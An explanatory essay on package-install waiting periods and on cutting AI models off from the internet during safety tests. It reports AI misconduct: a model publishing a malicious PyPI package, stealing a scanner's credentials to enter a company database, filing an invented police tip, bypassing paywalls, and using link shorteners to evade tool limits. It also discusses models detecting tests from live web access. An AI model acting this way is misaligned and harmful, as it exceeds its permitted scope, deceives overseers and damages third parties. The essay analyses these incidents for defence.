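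If a user exempts a package from the delay because its publisher is trustworthy, an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can reach that user immediately. The attack on axios involved a trusted publisher's account. Tying the exemption to a published security warning, as Hex does, is probably safer because the attacker would also need a reason for a warning to be published.

### Someone has to install first

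Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people don't. Those who install a new package immediately serve as unpaid testers. Some of them get hacked, the registry removes the package, and everyone who waited is safe. Paterson thinks this can't be a sustainable or moral system for everyone.

A simple model shows when the objection matters. Suppose that somebody notices an attack after $k$ installations, that $\rho$ systems would normally install the package each hour, and that a share $a$ of them wait. The time until discovery is

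$$W = \frac{k}{\rho(1-a)}.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 500$, discovery takes two hours if nobody waits and 20 hours if 90% do. If 99% wait, it takes 200 hours, or more than eight days. A seven-day wait would then end before anyone had noticed the attack, and the people who waited would start installing the malicious version.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out security companies and registries that examine new packages without waiting for victims. If they find most attacks, waiting can work even when everyone does it. Debian, a version of Linux, relies on a similar delay. New package versions first enter its "unstable" collection and usually take two to ten days to move to the next one, depending partly on whether automatic tests are available. Paterson would also move the delay to the registry, which would hold new uploads in a queue.

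During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems installed and ran it. Under a waiting period, a system can't install a version until a set time after its publication. Any wait longer than an hour would have prevented these installations, and a one-day wait would have left about 23 hours to spare. According to Anthropic, the model published three versions, but the wait applies to each one separately, so a one-day wait would have blocked them all.

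Anthropic says PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. This weakens Paterson's objection, though the company doesn't say whether activity on the 15 systems helped trigger the removal.

One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The model's package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get into the company's database. A scanner that waited a day would be useless as an early warning, so a general waiting period would probably not have prevented this, the most serious consequence of the attack. The company needed to isolate the scanner from its credentials. Waiting periods protect ordinary users partly by leaving the risk to professional testers, who can also be careless.

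A waiting period also restricts installing a package but not publishing one. If Anthropic had imposed one on Mythos 5, the model could still have uploaded its package.

Seth Larson, who asked Nesbitt to compare the tools, wants all of them to support a rolling delay so that responses to autonomous attacks come "back into the realm of human intervention." An AI agent can write and publish a malicious package faster than people can examine it. A delay of a few days gives people time to do so, even if the attacker's model has no recency limit.

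### Suspending internet access during tests

AI developers have also cut models off from the internet during safety tests. They did this to stop the models from acting on real systems, but it removes most sources of recent information as well.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the policy for cybersecurity tests. By default, these should run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone should verify the isolation before every test. Anthropic said such tests are especially risky because they favor models that persist and find creative ways around obstacles, and because developers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behavior is likely to appear. In its September analysis, Anthropic said the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. According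 to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

In October, the company went further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of unwanted behavior online:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, identifies this as an invented tip to the police.
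- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool it used to open web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less severe than in the earlier incidents. It still suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not only those for cybersecurity.

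A recency limit would not have prevented this behavior. A fee, a form and a basic software flaw can all be years old, and the model caused trouble by acting on websites rather than reading new ones. The shortened links also show how an agent can get around a restriction based on addresses. OpenAI's rule about public addresses should catch a new short link, since no crawler would have recorded it yet, but a short link that is already public might pass.

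A model tested without internet access can use only what it learned in training and what the testers provide. This can make it look less dangerous than it will be once it has web search. In BountyBench, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better when given full reports of the security flaws than when given no hint. An offline test of known flaws therefore has to include the public reports that a real attacker could look up.

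Another drawback is that working internet access could become evidence that a model is in real use. Suppose 50% of real tasks involve live web pages, but only 1% of tests do. If real use and testing were equally likely beforehand, opening a live page would raise the probability of real use to about 98%. Testers could reduce this difference by giving the model a large archive of recently saved pages, which would also restore most of the missing information. But the archive would have to respond convincingly when the model tried to submit a form or create an account, which is much harder than storing pages.

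Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet. Before outside testers run such tests on unreleased models, it wants to establish whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. It also asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet, rather than as claims that it has no access. The configuration mistake in the earlier tests would not have made an instruction false.

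### What old information costs

The most direct drawback of a package waiting period is that security fixes arrive late. Willison notes that attackers can exploit a flaw for every hour that the update repairing it is delayed. Some attackers were already exploiting the flaw before a fix existed.

The delay costs nothing, however, to anyone who would have updated later anyway. If an owner normally installs a fix $m$ days after its release, a waiting period of $w$ days changes this to

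$$\max(m,\; w).$$

A seven-day wait leaves the most careful owners, who would have installed the fix on the first day, exposed for a week. It doesn't affect owners who would have taken 30 days anyway. In the Qualys records, about 32% of flaws were closed within a week of being listed as exploited. This gives a rough idea of how many repairs a seven-day wait without exemptions might postpone, although Qualys measured from the listing rather than from the release of the fix, and covered all kinds of software.

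Lengthening a delay soon adds too little protection to justify the longer wait. The security company Snyk applies a 21-day delay to its automatic upgrades, and users can't change it. Compared with a seven-day delay, this could have stopped at most two more of the ten attacks in Woodruff's sample, but it would triple the wait for an update that someone would otherwise install immediately. Most of the benefit comes early because most malicious versions disappear early, whereas a missing fix leaves users exposed for the whole delay.

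Exempting security updates avoids much of this problem, but only when a tool can recognize them. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the version containing the fix is then delayed like any other. Willison advises watching release notes and security warnings closely, but this takes regular work that an automatic delay was supposed to save.

How much accuracy a model loses by using a stored search index depends on the subject. In the test by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 kept nearly three-quarters of its forecasting accuracy with news that was about seven weeks old on average. An index a few days behind would probably reduce accuracy much less on most questions, but it could still lack a crucial fact. In Vaughan's example, a stored index may not show that a software library changed yesterday in a way that breaks existing programs. Such errors are probably most common with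 young libraries such as PyTorch, the subject on which the performance of Li and colleagues' models fell the most.

Several delays together can hide an error that would be noticeable if there were only one. Suppose that a developer discloses a serious flaw in version 4.1 of a package on Monday and releases version 4.2 to fix it. On Wednesday, a coding agent needs the package. Its model finished training months ago, when 4.1 was the latest version. Its search index has a copy of the package's website from the previous Friday, which recommends 4.1. Its package manager waits seven days before offering new releases, so it doesn't offer 4.2.

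The agent would install the vulnerable version, and all three sources would support that choice. Removing only the waiting period might not prevent this, because an agent that follows the stored instructions could still request version 4.1 by name. The agent needs a current source of security warnings. A list of package versions with known flaws would be enough for it to reject 4.1, and would give an attacker far less room to plant instructions than live web search would.
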